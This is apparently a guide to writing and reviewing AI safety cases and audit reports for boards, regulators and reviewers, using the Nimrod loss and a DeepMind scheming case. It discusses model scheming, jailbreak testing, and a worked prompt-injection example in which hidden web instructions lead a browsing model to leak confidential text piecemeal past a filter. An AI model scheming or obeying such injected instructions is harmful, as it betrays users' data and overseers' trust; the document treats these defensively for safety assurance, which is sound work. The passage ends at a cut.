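# Writing AI Safety Cases and Audit Findings for Different Overseers and Decision-Makers

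## What safety cases and audit reports are, and how they lead to a decision

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system, used in a particular way and setting, is safe enough, together with the evidence for each step. The system's developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to build, release or license the system. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's systems, practices or safety claims against stated criteria, and an audit report gives the examiners' findings. Engineers in nuclear power, aerospace, rail and defence have used safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Readers of these documents range from engineers who can rerun a test to board members who have never seen one but must decide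 whether to approve a release.

### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a shift in regulation, from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they met them. The operators knew their own plant best, and fixed rules tended to fall behind in industries that changed quickly. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys, and the method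 has also spread to aerospace and self-driving cars.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), who recommend the method to AI developers, found that most practitioners consider it effective but that few empirical studies exist. Habli and colleagues, who also advocate safety cases and propose their own method, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible. Safety cases can also become paperwork that does little for safety, a well-known problem that the official review drew attention to after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

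The precedent also may not carry over to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that people usually justify safety cases for AI by their record in other industries, and that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt the techniques used there. In those industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most published work on safety cases for frontier AI concerns a finished model and the tests its developer ran shortly before release. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

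The criticism is fair to much of the literature, though Buhl and colleagues do tell developers to begin the case early and update it after release. Practice has also begun to cover development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It said it was still working towards full safety cases. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, write that nobody yet knows how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe, so nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case. An AI document that is called a safety case may therefore not contain what an aviation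 regulator would expect.

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch each part for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use.

The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the developer commits to showing that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Few developers could defend a number like that today, so early cases may use a substitute objective, such as showing that the model stays below certain capability thresholds.

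In the argument, the developer breaks the objective down into claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence is enough to support them. The sketch uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of the listed capability red lines. This is the easiest kind of argument to make with existing methods, but it no longer applies once a model crosses one of those lines. The developer must then argue that safeguards will contain the model or that the model can be trusted with the capability, and the methods for supporting either claim are much less mature.

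Evidence is whatever supports the claims. For the imaginary model, it includes capability test results and the script that produced them, a record of how experts chose the red lines, and a report from outside red-teamers, who deliberately tried to make the model or its safeguards fail.

The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, the public can use the model only through the developer's interface, and a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The developer also allows a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. When improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

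Two conventions distinguish a safety case from an ordinary technical report. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise, and the conclusion must be about outcomes. "We used the best available tests" doesn't qualify as a conclusion because it describes a process, and a developer could truthfully say it about a dangerous system.

A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 shows what happens when a part is missing. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure but could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they supplied their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to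 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and controls Android, Search and Gmail. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so the missing details may exist inside the company, but anyone relying on the published version would have had to guess at them.

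### Other documents that readers confuse with safety cases

Developers and outside groups publish several other kinds of safety document. Much of the same material appears in all of them, but they differ in how much of the reasoning the author has done.

| Document | Who writes it | What the author claims | What the reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer | The system is safe enough within a stated scope | Whether every step of the argument holds |
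| Red-team report | Attackers working for the developer or independently | With these methods and this much effort, we achieved this | Whether real attackers would do as well, and how much harm would follow |
| Audit report | Independent examiners | The system, practice or claim meets, or fails, these criteria | Whether the criteria were the right ones, and what to do about a failure |
| Risk report | The developer | The risks from our models are about this large, for these reasons | Whether that much risk is acceptable |
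| System card | The developer | We tested this model in these ways and applied these safeguards | How the results add up to a conclusion about safety |

Red-team results are probably the easiest of these to overinterpret. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. FAR.AI cautioned that meeting its standard does not make a model secure. The result for the latter two models shows only that one search, built from publicly documented techniques, found no universal jailbreaks. To use that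 result in a safety case, a developer would also need to argue that the search resembled what a capable attacker would try.

A risk report can closely resemble a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight numbered claims about misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, followed by limitations and an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic expresses different degrees of confidence, rating unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", but catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall assessment is Anthropic's own, and a regulator or director still has to decide whether that level of risk is tolerable, by a standard that may differ from the company's. Risk reports also cover more than one model and one release. In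 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind the reports, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an assessment of overall risk that Anthropic intends to update every three to six months and that includes risks competitors' models already pose.

System cards, which developers publish when they release a model, state less of the reasoning than safety cases do. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments, and that a first safety case could simply write them out. Suppose a card reports that a model scored poorly on a test of laboratory biology. Readers are likely to conclude that the model would be of no use to someone making a weapon. That conclusion assumes that the test measures what such a person would need, and a safety case would have to state and defend that assumption.

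Audit reports and red-team reports often become evidence in a safety case. An auditor can also examine the whole case, which is close to what the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case did, using an established assurance method as their criteria. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for all its frontier models on which risks to measure and at what thresholds to act. Showing that a model complied with the framework does not complete a safety case, because the developer must also explain why compliance makes the model safe enough.

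### Writing, reviewing, deciding

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company tests it, and a decision-maker uses it to approve, restrict, delay or stop the activity. In a company, one team might write the case, a separate team review it, and senior management make the decision. A regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. Outsiders may supply a piece of evidence, answer a single question for the reviewer (by rerunning one evaluation, for example), or examine the entire case.

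Separating writer from reviewer matters because people who have spent months arguing that a system is safe are poorly placed to notice that it isn't. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends two layers of challenge before any outsider sees the case. The team that wrote it challenges its own argument in regular sessions, and then uninvolved experts from elsewhere in the organisation look for further flaws. Outside evaluators still find things that insiders miss, partly because they have no strong bias towards confirming that the system is safe. Outside review is slow. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They also studied DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company clarified what it meant by the top-level claim.

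The UK AI Security Institute's version of the process adds a step for returning a case to its writer. As Buhl, Hilton and colleagues draw it, the writer sends the case to a red team, which either approves it or rejects it and returns it with feedback. If the red team approves the case, it goes to the decision-maker, who has the same choice. The two may reject a case for different reasons. The red team might return it because a claim lacks support. The decision-maker might accept every claim but return the case because its scope leaves out customers the company plans to sell to, or because the remaining risk is more than they are willing to accept. The writer needs to know why the case was returned, since more test results will not fix a case that the decision-maker rejected for its scope.

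A safety case can also inform decisions other than whether to launch a model. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give the example of an incident team that sees a new jailbreak on social media and goes back to the safety case to check whether existing safeguards already address it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. An advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may become involved at a higher level. Who has the authority to decide varies by developer and legal system.

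### Why one text serves these readers badly

A reviewer reads a safety case to find the step that fails. The decision-maker has to know what follows if it does.

DeepMind's case rests on two premises. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes the first premise. It cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to market in 45 minutes, and the 2024 CrowdStrike update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Neither incident required stealth, because the change went through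 a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

It is debatable how much this weakens the case. CrowdStrike's loss exceeds the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, but Knight's does not. Both episodes were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its case concerned deliberate concealment. The reviewers could answer that the published scope never excluded mistakes. To settle the question, a technical reader needs the exact wording of the premise, the sources DeepMind cited for it and the details of the tests.

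An executive deciding whether to let the model work on the company's code could read all of that and still not know what to do. It would help them to know that if the first premise is wrong, a poor score on stealth tests no longer rules out severe harm. Safety would then depend on which systems the model can change and who checks the changes, both of which an executive can control. The published case was not much help here, since the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research.

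Length makes the problem worse. When Anthropic introduced some sketches of safety arguments, it estimated that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Reviewers, too, may lack background knowledge. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that authors may write as though the reviewer knew the system as well as its developers do, which is rarely true, and that reviewers who have to search for the argument may end up commenting on the presentation.

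One reason to use a single text is that, as Buhl and colleagues argue, an explicit argument helps decision-makers who do not know the system well by telling them why each piece of evidence matters. A stack of test results doesn't do this. But the person signing may still not understand the argument, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think the gap between what is written and what people understand is widening. Writing a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. Now reviews are hurried, and an AI system can generate a coherent document that no person has thought through.

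Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a short case claiming to understand enough to make this particular decision, and listing whatever they have not grasped and whether it matters. The claim covers the decision, the way the organisation has framed it, the system in its setting, and the justification for calling the system safe. They worked through an example for a fictional robotics company and devised tests of understanding, but have not yet tried those tests on anyone. These four topics are still a useful check on a draft, because a conventional safety case deals at length with the justification and, through its scope, with the system, but may contain very little about the decision or the alternatives that someone ruled out before the decision-maker saw the file.

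## Finding out who will read the report and what they can decide

A writer cannot describe a decision or its alternatives without knowing who will make it. In a small company, one conversation may be enough to find out. In a large one, the person who signs off may never meet the people who tested the model, and several others in between can delay the decision or change its terms. The writer needs to identify everyone who can approve, delay or change the decision before drafting, because these readers determine how much to explain, what evidence to include and which question the report has to answer.

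### A procedure to complete before writing

1. Write the decision in one sentence, with its date and the options. "Whether to release the model" is too vague. A usable version would be "On 14 December, whether to give 300 business customers the model with web browsing, give it to them without browsing, or wait for more tests."
2. Find out who will sign, and work backwards from that person. List everyone who can approve the decision, block it, delay it or only advise on it. List people rather than departments, since two members of one department may have different powers.
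3. For each person, record what they know about the subject, how independent they are of the developer, what confidential evidence they may see, how many hours they have for reading, and what standard they will apply.
4. Ask each person what they expect somebody else to have checked, and compare the answers.
5. Send the list to everyone on it for correction. Revise it if the date, the scope or any of the people change.

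Job titles are a poor guide to authority. A security manager with no vote on a release may still delay it by taking three weeks to approve an outside assessor's user account. An adviser whose recommendations the chief executive has always followed has more influence than the organisation chart shows. People also sign reports for different purposes. One person signs to confirm that the report is accurate as far as they know, another to confirm that it follows company policy, and another to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards in the report are applied. Someone accepting the risk needs a much fuller description of what could go wrong than someone checking the report against policy.

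A regulator's authority depends on the industry and the country. Buhl and colleagues write that regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways must approve a safety case before granting a licence. They also describe a weaker arrangement, in which developers send their cases to a regulator that has no power to stop the developers, and another in which the regulator consults a case afterwards to judge whether the developer was negligent. People who read a report after an accident will have plenty of time and will want to establish what the developer knew. The writer can't name these people in advance but can add a line for them to the list of readers.

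The writer should record separately how well a reader can test an argument and how well they know the system. A statistician might see that a test had too few trials but not know that engineers replaced the monitoring software last month. The UK Military Aviation Authority warns in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that organisations recognise the skill of building a safety case but often overlook the skill of criticising one. The writer can judge a reader's independence by asking who appoints them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they produced any of the evidence they will review.

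The writer should record reading time in hours, because a deadline is a poor guide to how long anyone will spend reading. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case worked on it for months, whereas a director who receives a file ten days before a meeting may give it one evening. The standard a reader will apply is usually the hardest entry to fill in, because people seldom state theirs. One reader may want to know whether the company followed its own safety framework, and another whether the risk is lower than that of a model already on the market. Asking "What would make you say no?" tends to get a more useful answer than asking what the standard is.

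This is an example entry for a fictional company. The chair of the board's safety committee can require management to fix a problem and can ask the chief executive to delay. She ran a hospital group, has never worked on AI, and has no financial tie to the company beyond her director's fee. She may see the full report but not the test prompts, and she has two hours to read it. She applies the risk threshold in the company's published framework, and she expects the outside auditor to have checked that misuse monitoring works. If the auditor's entry shows a plan to check only that the monitoring is switched on, the writer can see the gap between the two before starting the report.

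### The Nimrod safety case

A well-documented example of such a gap comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

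The Nimrod's safety case was completed the year before the accident. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Three organisations had worked on the safety case. BAE Systems, the contractor, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, the customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

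BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some were in both groups, including Hazard H73, which covered the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. According to Haddon-Cave, at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the others the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. Many of the unresolved hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work.

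QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, also signed off the work. The team had not read the reports carefully or properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated one of them, H73, "tolerable".

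Judging by their conduct, each of the three parties seems to have wrongly relied on another, though their private beliefs are harder to establish. The Ministry's team acted as though BAE had completed the analysis and QinetiQ had examined it. QinetiQ acted as though BAE's work needed no examination. BAE knew that its work was incomplete, and its recommendations for further work would have been useful only if the customer had read them and acted on them. Everyone could also take comfort in the assumption, which Haddon-Cave found to be widespread, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

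Asking each party what it had read would probably have exposed the problem at QinetiQ, but it might not have worked with BAE, which Haddon-Cave found had withheld the number of open hazards. Listing the readers doesn't protect against concealment unless at least one of them reads the evidence and has time to understand it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE's statement that the cause "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ promised to learn from the review.

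A list of only the people with authority would still have missed the best-informed readers. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped prepare the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who did know would have had trouble reading it because, according to the Military Aviation Authority, the full case was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

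The crews and engineers who worked on the aircraft could have corrected several statements in the safety case by reading the relevant pages, without any training in safety cases. The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started, but that part had no such system. It stated that the hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting, when crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a fuel coupling leaking at one in a million flying hours, although by 2006 the aircraft in service were leaking about once a fortnight.

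Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry keep the method but have the regulator and the armed services prepare the documents instead of paying contractors to do it. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. He also proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have one case, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks. He wanted the cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". For the wider system he set out four principles, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists as leadership, independence, people and simplicity. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010.

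Only some of this applies directly to AI. The Ministry was paying a manufacturer to argue that the Ministry's own aircraft were safe, so bringing the work in-house gave it to the organisation whose crews were at risk. An AI developer already writes its own safety cases, and many of the people at risk are outside the company. The advice about operators applies with little change, so the list should include the staff who answer misuse alerts, respond to incidents and give the model access to company systems, even if they cannot approve or block anything.

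### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments. An analysis in the National Law Review sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model might break into technical systems
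- an internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems in them

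The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, the accord gives White House readers no authority over an individual release.

The four layers give a writer a useful first list of readers, but most of the important details are still missing. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test or report, or whether anyone must publish the results. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the government has not appointed a common auditor, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company may therefore choose and pay its own auditor. Such an auditor can still do good work, but the writer should record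 the arrangement because later readers will want to know.

The accord also does not settle who can stop a release. The board committee must see that management fixes problems, but the signatories did not agree on what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious one shortly before a launch. The committee might be able to block the release, or only to ask management for a plan. This depends on the company's own rules, which the writer should check before deciding whether to address the committee as a decision-maker or as an overseer.

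The accord's standard for both the internal team and the external auditor is also narrow. Each assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all attempts at misuse. An auditor could correctly report that it does, and everyone in the chain could do their job without anyone asking whether half is enough. Railway inspectors met this problem decades ago. Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech quotes a former inspector of railways, Major Holden, who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom addressed whether the safety case itself was adequate. A company following the accord can avoid this by assigning that question to a named person, who could be the auditor if the contract allows it.

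### Approval at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before internal use and again before public release, so a writer there has to prepare for at least two decisions. A report that was adequate for the first may not be adequate for the second. For instance, employees might use the model on the company's own code, while the public might use it for almost anything.

OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, so the writer still needs the name of the person who acts on them. The writer also needs to know whether the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has to agree, can reverse the decision, or only hears about it afterwards, because each role calls for a different document. If the committee can reverse a release, it needs enough of the argument to judge the decision for itself. If it is only informed, a shorter account of the decision and its reasons may be enough.

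Part of the authority at Anthropic lies outside ordinary management. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, describe the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its mission. Trust-appointed directors now form a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms, the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and few people understand the powers shareholders retain to override the trust.

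In Yoshino and Lemos's account, the trust has influence through the directors it appoints, and they do not describe the trustees approving or blocking individual models. A writer at Anthropic would therefore list the directors as overseers of management and the trustees as readers with indirect authority, and would add the name of whoever signs the release. The shareholders' powers belong in the notes on independence, because a director's freedom to say no depends partly on who can overrule or replace the trustees who appointed them.

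At either company, the writer should take these names and powers from the version of the safety framework that will be in force when the decision is made. Even that version may not match practice. If it names a committee that has never met to consider a release, the writer should ask who has made past release decisions.

### Independence and hands-on knowledge

In most approval chains, the readers most independent of the developer know the least about the system. Buhl and colleagues observe that expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the companies that build it. Developers get more information than regulators, and get it earlier, and some of what their staff know is difficult to convey even when the law requires them to share it. Independent reviewers also tend to have less time. Someone on the development team has worked with the model for months, and a colleague from another team can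 easily ask them questions. An outside assessor may have only a few weeks and a fixed set of documents, and a regulator may have several other companies to oversee.

Insiders' knowledge comes with a wish to see their work succeed, so choosing between insiders and outsiders is a trade-off. The Nimrod case complicates it in two ways. First, QinetiQ was independent and presumably had the technical skill, but neither helped because it did not read the reports. Second, closeness to a system produces bias mainly when the person stands to gain from its approval. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss were as close to the aircraft as anyone could be, and they had strong reasons to want the truth about it. As the head of Air Command, Sir Clive Loader, pointed out, they had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

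A writer can ease the trade-off by asking different readers to check different things. The people who run the system can confirm that the report describes it correctly. An independent reviewer can then concentrate on whether the conclusion follows, without spending much of the review working out how the monitoring is set up. The reviewer should also see the first group's corrections, because many corrections would be a reason to distrust the rest of the report.

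The trade-off is hardest for new review bodies, because they start with little experience of any kind. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by receiving safety cases without any power to penalise a developer or restrict a release. The regulators would learn how to review a case, and governments would add enforcement powers only if there were evidence that future models posed serious risks. By the same reasoning, a new audit body or board committee would advise on its first few cases before it could veto one. An inexperienced body with a veto might block a sound release because it misunderstood a test. It might also approve an unsound release and falsely reassure everyone who relied on its approval.

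The main objection to waiting is that the evidence of serious risk may be serious harm itself. Companies can also easily ignore advice. Yoshino and Lemos argue that an oversight body should have binding power over the company from the outset, funding that the company cannot withdraw, and control over its own membership. They are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. The board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual posts and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, so it rejected or ignored the rest.

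These figures only partly support the objection. Meta can restore a post the next day if the board was wrong to remove it, whereas wrongly blocking a model may delay its developer by months, and wrongly approving one may cause harm that nobody can undo. Meta's record also shows that a company may follow most of the advice it receives, though some of those recommendations may have been easy to accept. Yoshino and Lemos would require the company to reply in public to advice that doesn't bind it, and that requirement could apply from a new body's first day. The requirement and a fixed date for deciding whether to give the body binding powers would together answer much of the objection. An advisory period with no end date is harder to defend, because the developer has little reason to want it to end.

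The report's last page depends on whether its reader advises or holds a veto. An adviser needs room to recommend conditions, and the decision-maker needs to see which ones the developer accepted or rejected, and why. A body with a veto needs to know exactly what it would be approving, including the model version, the users and the date the approval lapses.

### Readers and their questions

The table is a starting point for the list. Each reader's authority varies between companies and countries, so the writer should correct the second column first.

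| Reader | Usual authority | Expertise and closeness to the system | Question the reader must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who run or monitor the system | Advise | Know its daily behaviour best; may never have read a safety case | Does the report describe the system as we actually run it? |
| Internal review team | Can return the report to its writer | Technically strong; independent of the writers but not of the company | Which step in the argument is weakest, and does it hold? |
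| Company advisory group | Recommends | Broad technical and policy knowledge; limited time for each model | Should we approve, restrict or delay, and on what conditions? |
| Executive who signs | Approves, restricts, delays or stops | Knows the business; may not know the tests | Do I accept the remaining risk for this use? |
| Outside assessor or auditor | Advises, unless a contract or law gives more power | Knows the methods; depends on the developer for evidence | Do the evidence and the controls support what the company claims? |
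| Independent board committee | Oversees management; may or may not be able to stop a release | Often has no AI specialists; meets a few times a year | Has management dealt with the problems, and can it safely proceed before it has? |
| Regulator | Ranges from receiving reports to refusing a licence | Knows the law and compares companies; learns about the system late | Does this meet the legal standard, and what should we require if it doesn't? |
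| Legislator | Can change the law but seldom decides on a single model | Usually a generalist with very little time | Do the present rules deal with this risk? |
| Customers and the public | No formal authority; can decline to use the system or object to it | Varies widely; see only the published version | Can I rely on this system, and for what? |

The same person sometimes appears in two rows. An executive who sits on the advisory group and also signs the release has to answer both questions. The writer should ask them separately, because the executive can easily make a recommendation on technical grounds and forget to decide whether the risk is worth taking. A row may also be empty. If there is no one to ask whether the controls are good enough, the writer should tell whoever will sign while there is still time to appoint somebody.

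## Laying out the argument so that a reviewer can test it

Once the writer knows who will read the safety case and what those readers can decide, the writer drafts the full version, with every claim, the evidence the developer relies on, and the known objections with their answers. The writer later shortens this version for boards, regulators and the public, so any mistake in it will carry over. Its main reader is the reviewer, who has to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and can check only the steps that are written down.

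### Building the argument

1. State the top claim and its scope in one or two sentences. Include the outcome that must not happen, the system version, the users and the dates.
2. Divide the top claim into subclaims, each of which could turn out to be false. "Monitoring" is only a heading, whereas "Staff see every alert within an hour" is a claim.
3. Explain why the subclaims, taken together, are enough to establish the claim above them.
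4. Keep dividing until evidence can settle each of the lowest claims. Attach the evidence and explain why it supports the claim.
5. Look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might fail. Record each one with its answer, or mark it as open.

Step 3 is easy to skip because the subclaims usually look sufficient to the person who chose them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, gives an example from software testing. A writer claims that a test process is sound because the method of judging results and the procedure are both sound, and the testers tested the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could spoil the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby would add that condition as a "side claim" with its own evidence, such as a systematic search for other ways testing can go wrong.

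They want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. Early drafts will contain steps that only make the conclusion likely. For these, they suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence, so that nobody forgets the gap. A writer who can never close the gap should say so and give that step special attention.

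If an argument requires every subclaim to be true, adding subclaims can also weaken it. If five independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined part of a cyber misuse case with this structure and conjectured that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in its lowest-level claims, especially those about future events. Supporting the same claim with several different lines of argument might help, because the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

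For step 4, the writer should ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the evidence is a low test score. A low score is what we would expect from a model without the ability, but we might also expect it from a capable model if the testers wrote poor prompts. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of this, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. With e for the evidence and c for the claim, it is:

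(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is near zero for weak evidence, approaches 1 for strong evidence, and is negative for evidence against the claim. To take invented numbers, if a model without the ability would score low 95% of the time, and a capable model tested with little effort would score low 60% of the time, the measure is about 0.23. If the testers spend a month trying to get the best performance out of the model, that 60% might fall to 10%, which raises the measure to 0.81. The reviewer sees the same low score in both cases, and so needs to know how hard the testers tried. Bloomfield and Rushby think that "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough in place of numbers.

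For step 5, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) lists three kinds of doubt: the claim may be wrong, the evidence may be wrong, or both may be right but the link between them weak. Its example of a weak link is a claim that programmers are competent because they have all attended training. The attendance records are accurate, but the course was two years ago and focused on a different programming language, and the teacher had never taught it before.

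### A worked branch

In the earlier example, a decision is due on 14 December about whether to give 300 business customers a model with web browsing. One danger is that a web page contains hidden instructions telling the model to send a customer's confidential text to an attacker. The writer might set out that branch of the argument as follows.

- **Claim C1:** From 14 December to 14 June, hidden instructions on web pages will not cause a serious leak from any of the 300 listed customers. A serious leak means that a page or more of confidential text reaches an outsider.
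- **Scope:** Model version 4.2, with browsing on and memory of earlier conversations off.
- **Subclaim C1.1:** While browsing, the model cannot open a customer's stored files.
  - **Evidence E1:** The access settings, and a log of 2,000 attempts to open a file, all of which the system refused.
- **Subclaim C1.2:** A filter on outgoing requests stops the model from sending out confidential text that a user has pasted into the conversation.
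  - **Evidence E2:** A test with 500 web pages containing hidden instructions, in which the filter stopped every attempt to send a pasted document.
- **Side claim S1:** Stored files and pasted text are the only confidential text the model can reach while browsing.
  - **Evidence E3:** A map of where data can travel, drawn by a security engineer who did not build the feature.
- **Why this is enough:** If S1 is true, any leak has to come from stored files or pasted text. C1.1 rules out the first and C1.2 rules out the second.

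The writer then records the defeaters:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: The log in E1 came from version 4.1. | The link between E1 and C1.1 | Engineers repeated the test on version 4.2, and the system again refused every attempt. | Closed |
| D2: The model remembers earlier conversations, which may contain confidential text. | S1 | Engineers turned memory off during browsing, and the writer added this to the scope. | Closed |
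| D3: A web page could make the model send out a document a few words at a time. The filter checks each request separately, and the test pages all tried to send whole documents. | C1.2 | None yet. The security team will finish testing on 9 January. | Open; the head of security testing is responsible |

D3 is enough to stop a reviewer from accepting C1. The argument depends on both subclaims, so strong evidence for C1.1 cannot make up for a gap in C1.2. Calling C1.2 "largely supported" or leaving D3 for an appendix would be misleading. The writer can truthfully report that the filter stopped whole documents in the tests and that nobody knows whether it would stop a gradual leak.

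The new tests will finish almost four weeks after the decision. The executive could wait, launch without browsing, or prevent customers from pasting documents while the model is browsing, which would need a new scope and a new argument. The executive could also accept the risk and launch as planned. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain in a finished case if people have examined them and made a conscious decision about each, but not a credible doubt that would change the conclusion, as D3 would. Accepting the risk would not prove C1, so later versions of the case should continue to mark it as unproven.

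### Prose, diagrams or both

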